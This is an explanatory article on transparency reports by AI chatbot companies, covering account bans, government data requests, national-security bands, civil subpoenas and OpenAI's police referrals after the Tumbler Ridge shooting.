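# Transparency reports by AI chatbot companies: safety incidents, moderation and law-enforcement requests

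## What a transparency report is and where the practice came from

A transparency report is a public account, mostly in numbers, of how a company enforced its own rules and answered requests from authorities over a stated period. Internet companies have published such reports since 2010. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, have published figures going back to the first half of 2024.

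OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for January to June 2026. In those six months, OpenAI received 620 government requests for non-content data, meaning account details such as a name, an email address or payment records. It also received 146 requests for content, which is what users typed or uploaded and what the chatbot answered, and 28 emergency requests, which authorities make without the usual legal process because someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the channel through which companies report child sexual abuse to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The page also links to the reports that OpenAI files under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). It does not give the number of banned accounts or the number of users.

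Anthropic's equivalent page, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), has a different emphasis. Last updated on 23 July, it begins with the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned between January and June. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. The company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC. It reports government requests in separate files, the newest of which covers the second half of 2025.

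The number of NCMEC reports is the only headline figure that appears on both pages for the same half-year. The two counts, 126,597 and 15,079, don't show which company has the larger problem with child abuse material, because neither page gives a total number of users.

### Documents with similar names

AI companies publish several other things in the name of transparency, including system cards. A system card describes the tests and safeguards for one AI model, and the developer publishes it around the model's release. A transparency report instead covers what users and authorities did over some months and how the company responded.

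Threat-intelligence reports are closer to transparency reports because they concern users. They are case studies of misuse that describe who tried to do what with the chatbot and how the company noticed. Anthropic lists them under a separate heading from its enforcement figures, which makes sense because the company picks the cases. Readers learn a good deal about a few attackers but not how many others there were.

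The worst confusion comes from SB 53, a Californian law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, which uses the term "transparency report" for a different kind of document. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish one before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer may include all of this in a system card, and the report is essentially a system card. SB 53 has separate rules on safety incidents. The report doesn't have to cover bans, appeals or police requests, so a company can comply without publishing any figures of the sort that OpenAI and Anthropic put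 on the pages above.

### Government requests, 2010 to 2014

The practice began with worries about governments. Yahoo handed user data to the Chinese government, which imprisoned two dissidents, Wang Xiaoning and Shi Tao. The outcry led to the Global Network Initiative, an organisation that holds technology companies to a set of principles, including public transparency. In the consultation report for its Santa Clara Principles, a later coalition of digital-rights groups credits this and similar efforts with leading to the first transparency reports.

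Google launched its Government Requests tool in April 2010 with data for July to December 2009, and promised to update it every six months (Google, 2010). The tool showed the number of government requests for user data and for content removal, by country. Google also reported how many removal requests it had refused, but could not yet do the same for data requests. Its chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote that "greater transparency will lead to less censorship." Brazil made the most data requests in the first release, with 3,663, followed by the United States with 3,580 (Marketplace, 2010). The tool omitted China because the Chinese government treats censorship demands as state secrets.

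The ACLU of Northern California, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the tool but noted that Google counted requests, not the records requested. A single Justice Department subpoena for millions of records would therefore add only one to the total. Chatbot companies have partly addressed this problem. For the second half of 2024, OpenAI reported that it received 57 non-content requests, disclosed data in response to 43 of them, and disclosed data from 114 accounts.

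Microsoft, Twitter, LinkedIn, Dropbox and a few smaller firms followed Google over the next three years. In the summer of 2013, the public learned of PRISM, through which the US National Security Agency obtained private communications from users of large internet services. The revelations gave companies a sudden incentive to show how much, or how little, they handed over, and Yahoo and Facebook published their first reports within months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had campaigned for such reports since 2010, reviewed both. Facebook had received between 11,000 and 12,000 requests from the United States in half a year, covering 20,000 to 21,000 users, and had produced at least some data in 79% of cases. Yahoo reported 12,444 American requests covering 40,322 accounts, and split its disclosures into content (4,604 cases) and non-content (6,798), as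 OpenAI and Anthropic still do. EFF also noted that no law required the companies to give their customers this information.

Facebook's odd ranges reflect US government limits on publishing figures about national-security demands. Companies went to court over those limits, and in early 2014 the government agreed to let them publish figures for orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, though only in bands of 1,000 or, in some cases, 250, as Time reported. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* still uses bands for these orders. It gives an exact figure for ordinary police requests about consumer accounts, 27,412 in the second half of 2025, but only a range of "0 - 499" for US surveillance orders seeking content in the first half of that year.

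### Companies' own rules, and the Santa Clara Principles

These early reports left out most of what happens to users. Platforms rarely remove posts because of a court order, but they constantly remove posts that break their own rules, and no platform published figures on those removals until 2018. YouTube was the first, in April 2018, according to *Assessing YouTube, Facebook and Twitter's Content Takedown Policies* (Singh, 2019). Facebook followed in May and Twitter in December. Rosen (2018) announced Facebook's numbers in *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time* and told readers that they could now judge the company's performance for themselves.

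Whether they could do so depended on which numbers they got. In the same month, a coalition of advocates and academics issued the Santa Clara Principles, a minimum standard for how platforms should account for moderation. The original text has three parts. Under "Numbers", companies should publish how many posts and accounts were flagged and how many they removed or suspended, broken down by the rule violated, the format of the content, the source of the flag and the location of the users. Under "Notice", they should tell each affected user which clause the content violated and how the content was detected. Under "Appeal", they should offer review by a human who had no part in the first decision and give reasons for the result.

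Twelve companies endorsed the Principles, but by the time of the consultation on revising them, the Santa Clara Principles coalition judged that only Reddit had fully put them into practice. Singh, whose employer, New America's Open Technology Institute, helped write the Principles, had scored the three biggest platforms after one year. YouTube met all four recommendations on appeals, while Facebook and Twitter met three each. Of the 20 recommendations on publishing numbers, YouTube fully met four, Twitter two and Facebook none. The platforms were much more willing to tell a user why a post was removed than to tell the public how many posts were removed and on what grounds. Singh also found no item on numbers that all three fully reported, so nobody could compare them.

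The coalition revised the text in 2020 and 2021. In the second edition of the Santa Clara Principles, companies should report, by country and by rule:

- how much content they acted on and how many accounts they suspended,
- how many users appealed and how many of the appeals succeeded,
- how many posts or accounts the company restored unprompted after finding its own mistake.

The coalition also asks companies to report on state involvement (which authority made a request, and whether it relied on local law or on the company's rules) and on automation, including how accurate automated systems are in different languages. It wants the data published regularly, ideally every quarter, in a machine-readable format. Anthropic reports suspensions, appeals and successful appeals on its page, but it does not break them down by country or by rule, and it publishes half as often as the coalition would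 like.

### X stops and starts again

All this reporting was voluntary at first, so companies could stop. Twitter published a full report for the second half of 2021, but the next one didn't appear until September 2024, after Elon Musk had bought the company in 2022 and renamed it X. The new report covered January to June 2024 and had 15 pages, compared with 50 in the earlier one, according to Geek News Central's *X's First Transparent Report Since Elon Musk's Takeover* (2024), which relayed a WIRED article.

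Press accounts disagree about how much was missing from X's report. Digiday's *X brings back its transparency report for the first time since 2021* listed government requests among the missing elements, while Fortune (2024) reported 18,737 government requests for information in six months. WIRED mentions that X kept its data on government requests elsewhere on its website, which probably explains the difference. Digiday also found no data for the years between 2021 and the new report. X had reported some data for that period, however, because ABC News' *X releases its first transparency report since Elon Musk's takeover* compared the 5.3 million accounts that X suspended in early 2024 with the 1.6 million that the company had reported for early 2022.

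Because of the gap, readers can do little more than make that comparison. Suspensions more than tripled. Abuse on the platform may have grown, as Fortune inferred, but X could equally have suspended people more readily or faced a wave of crude spam accounts that were easy to catch. Half-yearly figures would at least have shown when the change came and whether it was sudden.

### The first chatbot reports

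Like Google, OpenAI began by reporting government requests. Its report for January to June 2024 is a single small table listing 29 non-content requests, 8 content requests and no emergency requests. OpenAI has used the same format every half-year since.

Anthropic included more in its first periodic report, published when it opened its Transparency Hub on 27 February 2025. The report covered banned accounts, appeals, overturned bans, reports to NCMEC and government requests (Anthropic, 2025). According to the page archived that day, in the second half of 2024 Anthropic issued 1.1 million bans, received 36,000 appeals, reversed 1,500 bans and reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC (Anthropic, 2025). It received one government request, for non-content data, and provided no data.

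The chatbot companies adopted a report format that others had designed, first for records requests like those made to telephone companies and then for public posts, and it fits their business imperfectly.

### How a chatbot differs from a social network

Most of the material moderated on a social network has an audience. Other people can see a post and report it, and X's users filed 224 million reports in the first half of 2024. Researchers and journalists can also look at public posts to check whether a company's figures are plausible. A conversation with a chatbot normally involves only one person. If that person is planning a fraud, nobody else can report it, and the company learns of it only if its own systems or staff detect it. Social networks also carry private messages, and some chatbots let users share conversations publicly, but chatbot conversations are usually private. A chatbot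 company's enforcement figures therefore depend much more than a social network's on how hard the company looks for misuse.

The second difference is that the company's own model writes half of every conversation. In the Santa Clara Principles, "content" means material that users generate, and "action" means enforcement against a user's content or account. Those definitions made sense for Facebook, which was moderating other people's speech, but for a chatbot they leave out the model's half. If a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager dangerous advice, the teenager has broken no rule, so there is no ban or appeal, and the episode isn't counted in any figure on Anthropic's page or OpenAI's.

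When a user asks for something forbidden, the model usually declines to answer. Refusal is probably the most common form of moderation a chatbot has, but neither company's page gives a number for it. The user gets no formal notice of the rule that applied and has nothing to appeal against. The Santa Clara coalition faced a similar problem when it considered covering autocomplete and recommendation systems. It left them out because, as the consultation report for the Santa Clara Principles explains, such actions are so frequent and their contexts so varied that the idea "seemed unworkable". Refusals are also frequent and varied, but a company could still publish an estimate from a sample of conversations, which is how Facebook measures something similar.

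### Counts, rates and prevalence

Almost every figure so far has been a count, such as the number of bans or requests. Dividing a count by a total (the denominator), such as the number of active users or conversations, gives a rate. Prevalence is the share of all users or conversations in which something occurs, including cases the company never found. An invented chatbot shows how much these measures can differ.

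| | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Users (the denominator) | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Users who write scam messages | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Accounts banned for scams (the count) | 500 | 2,000 |
| Bans as a share of users (the rate) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Scammers as a share of users (the prevalence) | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Scamming became half as common among users, and the company went from catching a quarter of the scammers to catching half. The ban rate stayed flat, but the number of bans quadrupled, so a newspaper might well report a surge in scams. A typical transparency report would contain only the third row.

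The second row is the hard one to fill in because it includes scammers the company hasn't detected. The standard method is to draw a random sample and check it by hand. If reviewers examined 10,000 accounts chosen at random in the first half-year and found 20 scammers, they would estimate a prevalence of 0.2%. Facebook has used this method since its first enforcement report, but with views instead of users. Schultz and Rosen (2018), in *Understanding the Facebook Community Standards Enforcement Report*, define prevalence as the estimated number of views of rule-breaking content divided by the estimated number of all content views. At a prevalence of 0.07% to 0.09% for nudity, between 7 and 9 of every 10,000 views would be of content that broke the nudity rule. Schultz and Rosen chose views because they assumed that a post does harm in proportion to how often people see it. That reasoning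 doesn't apply to a chatbot, where each answer typically has one reader, so the natural unit is the user or the conversation.

The same guide gives an example of why counts mislead. If spammers post 10 million copies of one malicious link and Facebook detects and deletes them all, the number of posts acted on jumps, though Facebook's detection hasn't improved. The next month the number drops sharply, even if detection has improved.

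A percentage in a transparency report doesn't necessarily measure how common violations are. X's 2024 report included a violation rate of 0.0123%, which, as Digiday explained, is the number of posts X removed or labelled divided by all posts made in the period. The rate leaves out posts that broke the rules but stayed up, so it would have been zero if X had moderated nothing.

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. If the total number of accounts also grew about tenfold, the ban rate hardly changed; if it grew fivefold, the rate doubled. Neither edition of the page gives that total, and even with it a reader could calculate only the rate of bans, not the prevalence of abuse.

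## Government requests for users' data

Counts of government data requests are the most reliable numbers in a transparency report, because a company knows how many subpoenas it received but can't know how many scammers it failed to catch. The counts are still easy to misread, because "request" covers everything from a letter asking a company to keep some files to a warrant for a year of conversations. They also include only demands from authorities, not reports that a company itself sends to the police or the CyberTipline.

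### What authorities can ask for

In the United States, most of the rules come from the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Its central provision, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* (18 U.S.C. § 2703), generally requires investigators to meet a higher standard to get more revealing data.

A subpoena is the easiest legal demand to obtain. Grand juries and many government agencies can issue one. Oracle (2026), in a report on the requests it receives, describes agency subpoenas as orders issued "without prior judicial oversight". With a subpoena, investigators can get the user's name and address, session times and lengths, network address and means of payment. For other non-content records, they need a court order, which a judge grants if they present specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. Both count as non-content requests,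 and investigators don't have to tell the user about either.

The police normally need a search warrant to get content. They must convince a judge that someone has probably committed a crime and that the data will contain evidence of it. The text of the 1986 law still allows investigators to get some older or remotely stored content with a subpoena if they notify the user. Large companies stopped accepting subpoenas for content after a federal appeals court held, in *United States v. Warshak*, that people reasonably expect their emails to be private. Microsoft, for example, now insists on a warrant for any content.

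Pfefferkorn (2026), a Stanford legal researcher, argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that federal communications privacy law covers conversations with a chatbot, although this isn't obvious. Courts have long treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, and they have counted search queries as content. On that reading, the government needs a warrant for both the prompt and the chatbot's answer. Federal agents seem to agree, since they cited the Act when they applied for a warrant to OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn concedes that they may have copied a template for email warrants. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

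For now, users depend partly on company policy. Under OpenAI's policy for government requests, in force since January 2026, the company discloses content to American police only with a warrant or its equivalent. xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which could allow disclosure on less than a warrant.

When an officer makes an emergency request, OpenAI may disclose data but doesn't have to. It asks the officer to describe the danger, explain why there is no time for legal process and show how the data would avert the harm. The company may delay telling the user if the notice could put someone in danger.

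A preservation request (18 U.S.C. § 2703(f)) from a government agency requires a company to keep a copy of an account's data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. The company hands nothing over at this stage. The agency uses the time to get a subpoena or warrant, and the copy remains even if the user deletes the conversations in the meantime. OpenAI says it may tell the user about such a request "when circumstances warrant".

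In national-security investigations, the FBI can use national security letters to obtain basic facts about a subscriber. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* explains that the FBI needs no judge's approval beforehand, and that Congress left this unchanged when it reformed the letters in 2015. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government can also obtain content through orders and directives, which a special court oversees. The FBI can forbid a company to mention a letter, though it must review the ban periodically. A company may never reveal an individual FISA order.

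OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to tell users about government demands for their data unless the law forbids it or an emergency or similar exception applies. OpenAI also promises to notify users once a secrecy order expires. How much these promises protect users depends on how often the law forbids notice, which neither company publishes. Microsoft does publish this figure, reporting that 32% of the U.S. demands it received in the second half of 2025 came with secrecy orders. Federal authorities obtained 1,473 of the 1,823 orders.

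### The series from 2024 to 2026

The table gives the number of requests received and, in brackets, the number for which the company disclosed data. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 | – |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) | – |
| OpenAI, January–June 2025 | – | – | – | – |
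| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) | – |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | – |
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1 (0) | 0 | 0 | – |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 | 7 |

OpenAI received 37 government requests for user data in the first half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026, about 21 times as many. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) predicted that more demands would follow once agencies learned that a company holds useful data and answers valid demands. Damien Diggs, a former US Attorney, made the same prediction two months later, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025). Content requests nearly doubled in the next half-year.

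Some of the growth in requests must reflect the growth of ChatGPT, but we can't tell from the request counts how much is due to greater police interest. Requests are still rare. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) puts ChatGPT's users at 800 million a week, so the 309 requests of late 2025 come to about one for every 2.6 million weekly users.

Anthropic reports so few government requests that one investigator filing several could noticeably change its totals. Its figures end in December 2025, so it is not yet known whether its requests jumped in 2026 as OpenAI's did.

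Both companies also report numbers of accounts, but they seem to count different things. OpenAI counts the accounts whose data it disclosed, which in late 2025 came to 307 for non-content requests and 84 for content requests. Anthropic appears to count the accounts that authorities asked about, since its report for late 2024 lists one account even though the company provided no data. Its figure of 55 accounts for non-content requests in late 2025 therefore does not seem comparable with OpenAI's 307.

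OpenAI's request counts have a smaller ambiguity. A warrant for someone's conversations often asks for their name and email address too, and could in principle be counted once or twice. Apple says that when a single request combines two types of legal process, it generally records only the highest, but OpenAI's reports contain no such rule.

### What a disclosure rate means

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in 65% of non-content requests (146 of 224), 83% of content requests (62 of 75) and 10% of emergency requests (1 of 10). Anthropic's rate for non-content requests was 35% (7 of 20). A request can fail for reasons unrelated to user protection, so the lower rate does not show that Anthropic protects its users better.

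Microsoft disclosed data in 66% of requests about consumer accounts, close to OpenAI's rate for non-content requests. It rejected 21% and found no data in the remaining 13%, so nearly four in ten of the unsuccessful requests failed because it had no data to disclose. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that Microsoft objected on principle, since its reasons include missing signatures, wrong dates and requests meant for another company. OpenAI's 78 unsuccessful non-content requests may have failed for a similar mix of reasons, but its table doesn't list reasons.

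A high disclosure rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that a company gives in easily or that the police have learned to write valid requests. OpenAI's higher rate for content fits the second explanation, because a judge has usually reviewed a warrant before the company receives it. A company may also have fought a demand that it counts as a disclosure, for example by persuading the police to accept one day of conversations instead of a year's.

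OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests. This could mean that the company was careful and the requests were weak, or that it made terrible mistakes when people were in mortal danger. Readers can't tell which without descriptions of the requests. Examples from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com and Tumblr, suggest why a company might refuse. Automattic refused an FBI request for data about a user who had posted a threat to kill "Zionist" because the threat had no particular target, date or place. It also refused an FBI request about a user who idolised the Columbine school shooters and expressed a possible wish to carry out a shooting, because it saw too little evidence of immediate danger. Reasonable people could disagree about the second decision.

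### National-security bands

Under 50 U.S.C. § 1874, a company subject to a secrecy requirement can report national-security demands in bands, using one of four formats. Two formats use half-yearly bands of 1,000 or 500 and report national security letters, orders for content and orders for other data separately. The other two use narrower bands but combine all types of demand. A company can report these combined figures in bands of 250 every half-year, or in bands of 100 once a year after a delay of at least a year.

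OpenAI reports national-security demands in bands of 250 and gave "0-249" for July to December 2025. Anthropic uses bands of 100, and its newest figure is "0-99" for the whole of 2024. These figures don't show which company received more, because either could have received none and the other the maximum in its band. The periods also don't overlap, and the two can't be compared for the whole of 2024 because OpenAI's report for the second half of that year has no national-security section.

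The reported range for accounts affected is more useful than the range for orders, because a small number of orders can affect many accounts. Microsoft received fewer than 500 FISA orders for content in the first half of 2025, yet they affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. OpenAI also reports a range of 0 to 249 accounts, far fewer than Microsoft.

Automattic writes "None" for every half-year from 2020 to mid-2025. It can do so because the bands apply to companies under a secrecy requirement, and a company that has received no orders isn't under one. OpenAI and Anthropic use bands, but I don't think this shows that they have received any orders. A company that wrote "None" for years and then switched to a band would reveal when its first order arrived, so a cautious company would use a band from the start.

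Under the two wider formats, a company must wait 540 days before including the first FISA order it receives for a given service. Microsoft uses one of these formats, reporting in bands of 500. If its Copilot chatbot counts as a new service and received its first such order in 2025, Microsoft's figures for that year could omit the order.

### A warrant for whoever typed these words

In October 2025, Brewster (2025) reported in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* on a warrant that sought a ChatGPT user through their prompts, whereas an ordinary warrant names an account. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting with the unidentified administrator of several child-abuse sites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. The agent obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the account behind them and hand over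 its other conversations, along with names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, and the government has since arrested a suspect.

Brewster called it the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. OpenAI had probably been counting warrants in its transparency reports for more than a year before one became public. Its tables show 21 content requests in 2024, 16 of which led to disclosure, and it gives search warrants as its example of a content request.

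Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly narrow because it sought only the account that had entered a specific prompt and received two long, specific answers. She worries that future warrants will be broader. A demand for everyone who searched for a certain street address, for example, might identify an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza driver. She calls the equivalent demand for chatbot users a "reverse prompt warrant". OpenAI's policy requires requests to identify accounts unambiguously, but if the company can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably find many the same way.

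Google's experience gives some reason for concern. After it began complying with geofence warrants, which cover every phone near a crime scene, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stores location data so that it could no longer comply. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Chatrie* that obtaining such location data is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, but it did not decide whether the warrant in the case was valid. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the ruling may also affect warrants for search terms. The ruling doesn't settle how courts will treat requests for chatbot prompts.

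A reverse prompt warrant would count as one request however many people it covered, but the number of accounts disclosed provides a partial check. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to 62 content requests. If every request covered at least one account not covered by the others, no single request exposed content from more than 23 accounts. That would rule out a mass disclosure of conversations in that half-year, at least among the requests OpenAI counted. The same calculation for non-content data allows up to 162 accounts in one request, so it is weaker evidence against a broad search.

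### Data that leaves by other routes

Private parties can also obtain conversations, and their requests aren't counted in either company's government figures. OpenAI has a separate procedure for civil subpoenas, which must come from or through a California court (OpenAI, 2026). The company promises to notify users where legal and appropriate, and may object if the party seeking the data hasn't first tried to get it from its opponent in the case.

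Civil demands can cover far more data than the police have obtained. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order that OpenAI turn over 20 million chat logs to the New York Times and other news organisations suing it for copyright infringement, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant conversations instead. In March the court ordered it to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs wanted evidence about OpenAI's models rather than about particular users, so these logs aren't comparable with a police file on a suspect. But the government table covers only a few hundred accounts and leaves these logs out, so it doesn't show all the data that has left the company.

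Other civil demands concern a particular person. In April 2026 a California judge told OpenAI to give a man's chat logs to lawyers for a woman who said he was stalking her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* covers the hearing). Two months later a New York judge quashed a subpoena to OpenAI in a business dispute. The plaintiffs had sought the prompts that a defendant without a lawyer used to prepare his case, and the judge found that such prompts deserve the protection courts give to preparations for litigation (*Assini v Hayward*, Fischer, 2026). A table of civil requests would show whether cases like these are common. Microsoft publishes one, and Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* counts private civil subpoenas separately from government ones.

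Police can also obtain chatbot records without asking the company. Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* describes how the FBI arrested a man named Heppner in November 2025 and seized devices from his home that held material he had produced with Claude. The defence identified 31 such documents, which agents could take without a request to Anthropic. Such seizures are one reason court records and transparency reports don't match. The Washington Post found at least 12 cases in two years that used chatbot histories, Racovsky (2026) notes in *ChatGPT como testigo*, while OpenAI alone disclosed content in response to 62 requests in six months.

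Requests about business customers are harder to classify. If the police want an employee's conversations with a chatbot that the employer pays for, Anthropic encourages them to ask the employer. The employer may then hand over everything without Anthropic recording a disclosure. Microsoft received 190 requests about business customers in late 2025, compared with 27,412 about consumers. It disclosed nothing in 96 of the 190 cases, because it rejected the request, it had no data, the police withdrew the request, or they went to the customer instead. It had to disclose content in 45 cases.

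Microsoft's report covers all its services together, from Outlook to Xbox, so none of its figures isolate Copilot. A company that runs both an email service and a chatbot may find it hard to count requests for each separately, since one warrant can ask for everything in an account. Google may have the same problem, as people can use its Gemini chatbot with their Gmail account. Comparing OpenAI's 794 requests with a total for Microsoft or Google would mostly compare requests for chatbot data with requests for email data.

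### How much detail to publish

Recent subpoenas to social networks show why privacy advocates want to know which agencies are asking for users' data and for what purpose. The Justice Department has tried to identify people who criticised the immigration agency ICE online, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics*. A lawyer for one of them described some of the posts as little more than swearing at the agency. EFF found 21 administrative subpoenas from the Department of Homeland Security in Reddit's transparency report for late 2025. It warns that its own list of such subpoenas is probably incomplete, because they usually become public only when a user challenges one or a company reports it. ICE has withdrawn some after challenges. If OpenAI received such a subpoena, its report would include it in the total of 620 non-content requests,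 without distinguishing it from a fraud inquiry.

An overall disclosure rate can obscure differences between countries. In one half-year, Automattic produced at least some data in response to 79% of 119 requests. The rate was 85% for the 111 American requests and zero for the eight from other countries. Automattic also breaks down requests by type of legal process, and 41% were subpoenas and 44% were search warrants. OpenAI received several times as many requests but publishes neither breakdown.

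The country listed for a request may not be the country where the investigation began. Foreign police who can't approach an American company directly must often go through a treaty process in which the US Justice Department and an American court approve the request first. The company might then count the request as American. OpenAI's Irish company handles requests about users in most of Europe under Irish law, so a request from a French or German investigation could be counted as Irish.

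Investigators have a fair argument against disclosing much more detail. The two content requests Anthropic received in late 2025 concerned eight accounts. If the company had named the agency and the suspected offence, someone in a small criminal group might have recognised the investigation and begun destroying evidence elsewhere. Details about methods can also hinder investigations, since a site administrator who has read about the Maine warrant will be less likely to discuss ChatGPT prompts with strangers. The law already allows secrecy on these grounds for national security letters, where the FBI can demand silence if disclosure might interfere with a criminal investigation.

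The risk of warning suspects is a much weaker argument against publishing figures by country or type of legal process, particularly once a company receives hundreds of requests. It is also weaker after a delay, when many suspects will already know they are being investigated. Automattic has published both breakdowns even for a total of only 119 requests, and has described several requests it refused, without identifying the users. Whether to name agencies and offences together is harder to decide, because the detail that would expose a politically motivated subpoena could also warn a suspect.

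## Reports to the police on the company's own initiative

Unlike a government request for data, a police referral starts with the company. Its staff read a user's conversations, conclude that the user may hurt somebody, and tell the police. Referrals are easy to confuse with emergency requests, because both concern a threat to someone's life and both usually bypass the courts. But police who make an emergency request already have a suspect or a victim in mind, while they may never have heard of the user named in a referral.

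After a company refers a user to the police, investigators may return with a warrant for the rest of the account, which the company also counts as a content request. Adding the totals for referrals and content requests would count some people twice.

Unlike emergency requests, which come from the police, the number of referrals depends on how closely the company watches its users and how strong the evidence must be before staff contact the police. OpenAI has already changed this evidence threshold once, so a rise in its referrals wouldn't necessarily mean that more users were dangerous.

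### From an automated flag to a referral

OpenAI explained its process in an April 2026 post, *Our commitment to community safety*. Software scans what users write and how they behave, using tools including classifiers (models that sort text into categories, such as harmless and threatening), reasoning models, blocklists, and programs that match files against known ones. When the software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding messages and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for a closer look.

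If the user has broken a rule that carries a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately and may close the person's other accounts. When a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

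To ban a user, a reviewer only has to decide whether the messages broke a rule, but to refer the user to the police, staff have to predict what that person will do offline. They can be sure that a user broke a rule and still have little idea what the user will do next, so most bans for violence don't lead to a police report. The test for police referral also covers only harm to others. If a user talks about suicide, ChatGPT should instead direct them to crisis support, and in rare cases OpenAI may alert a teenager's parents if they have linked their account to the teenager's.

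OpenAI doesn't list the structured criteria in the post, and it gives no figures for how many cases reach each stage.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 this process flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a young Canadian whose chats described gun violence. Staff debated whether to contact the Canadian police and decided not to, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026), which relayed reporting by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account and took no further action.

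Eight months later, in February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. When her name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

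Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting. Two days later, on 26 February, the company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. O'Leary confirmed that human reviewers had considered a referral in June 2025 but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold.

The word "imminent" may have mattered a great deal. The attack was eight months away, so even a reviewer who had foreseen it might have hesitated to call it imminent.

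By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. It had worked with mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts several months earlier, and its staff no longer expected a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before considering a referral. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it under the new criteria. This disclosure is unusually useful because it gives outsiders a real case that fell below the old threshold but meets the new one.

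The letter seems to imply that OpenAI changed the criteria before the attack, but O'Leary doesn't mention any review of the accounts it had banned under the old ones. A thorough review would presumably have found Van Rootselaar's account in time to tell the police.

In the letter, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess its automated systems' thresholds. It did not promise to publish the number of referrals. The closest commitment is to work with the government on the criteria, which would include "continuing to analyze" how OpenAI assesses risk and "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but this does not require OpenAI to publish anything.

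Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Local police already knew that Van Rootselaar was unstable, because they had been to her family's home after she started a fire while on drugs, so one more report might have changed nothing. But she had also built a game on Roblox that simulated a mass shooting in a mall, and had posted about guns on Reddit. The police, OpenAI, Roblox and Reddit each had part of this information, and an officer who saw the chats might have looked for the rest.

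### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI published its first referral figure on 30 October 2026, eight months after the letter. In a post about violence prevention and new protections for teenagers, it wrote that it "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" (July to September). *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest account of the post.

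Referrals are now a substantial part of OpenAI's contact with the police. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, or about 14 a quarter, so it seems to contact the police about a dangerous user roughly 14 times as often as they contact it with an emergency. It received 794 government requests of all kinds in the same half-year, or about 400 a quarter, twice the number of referrals. These ratios are rough because the figures for referrals and requests cover different periods.

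The 200 users OpenAI referred to the police that quarter were about one in four million of ChatGPT's users, if it still had the 800 million weekly users that the company reported in 2025.

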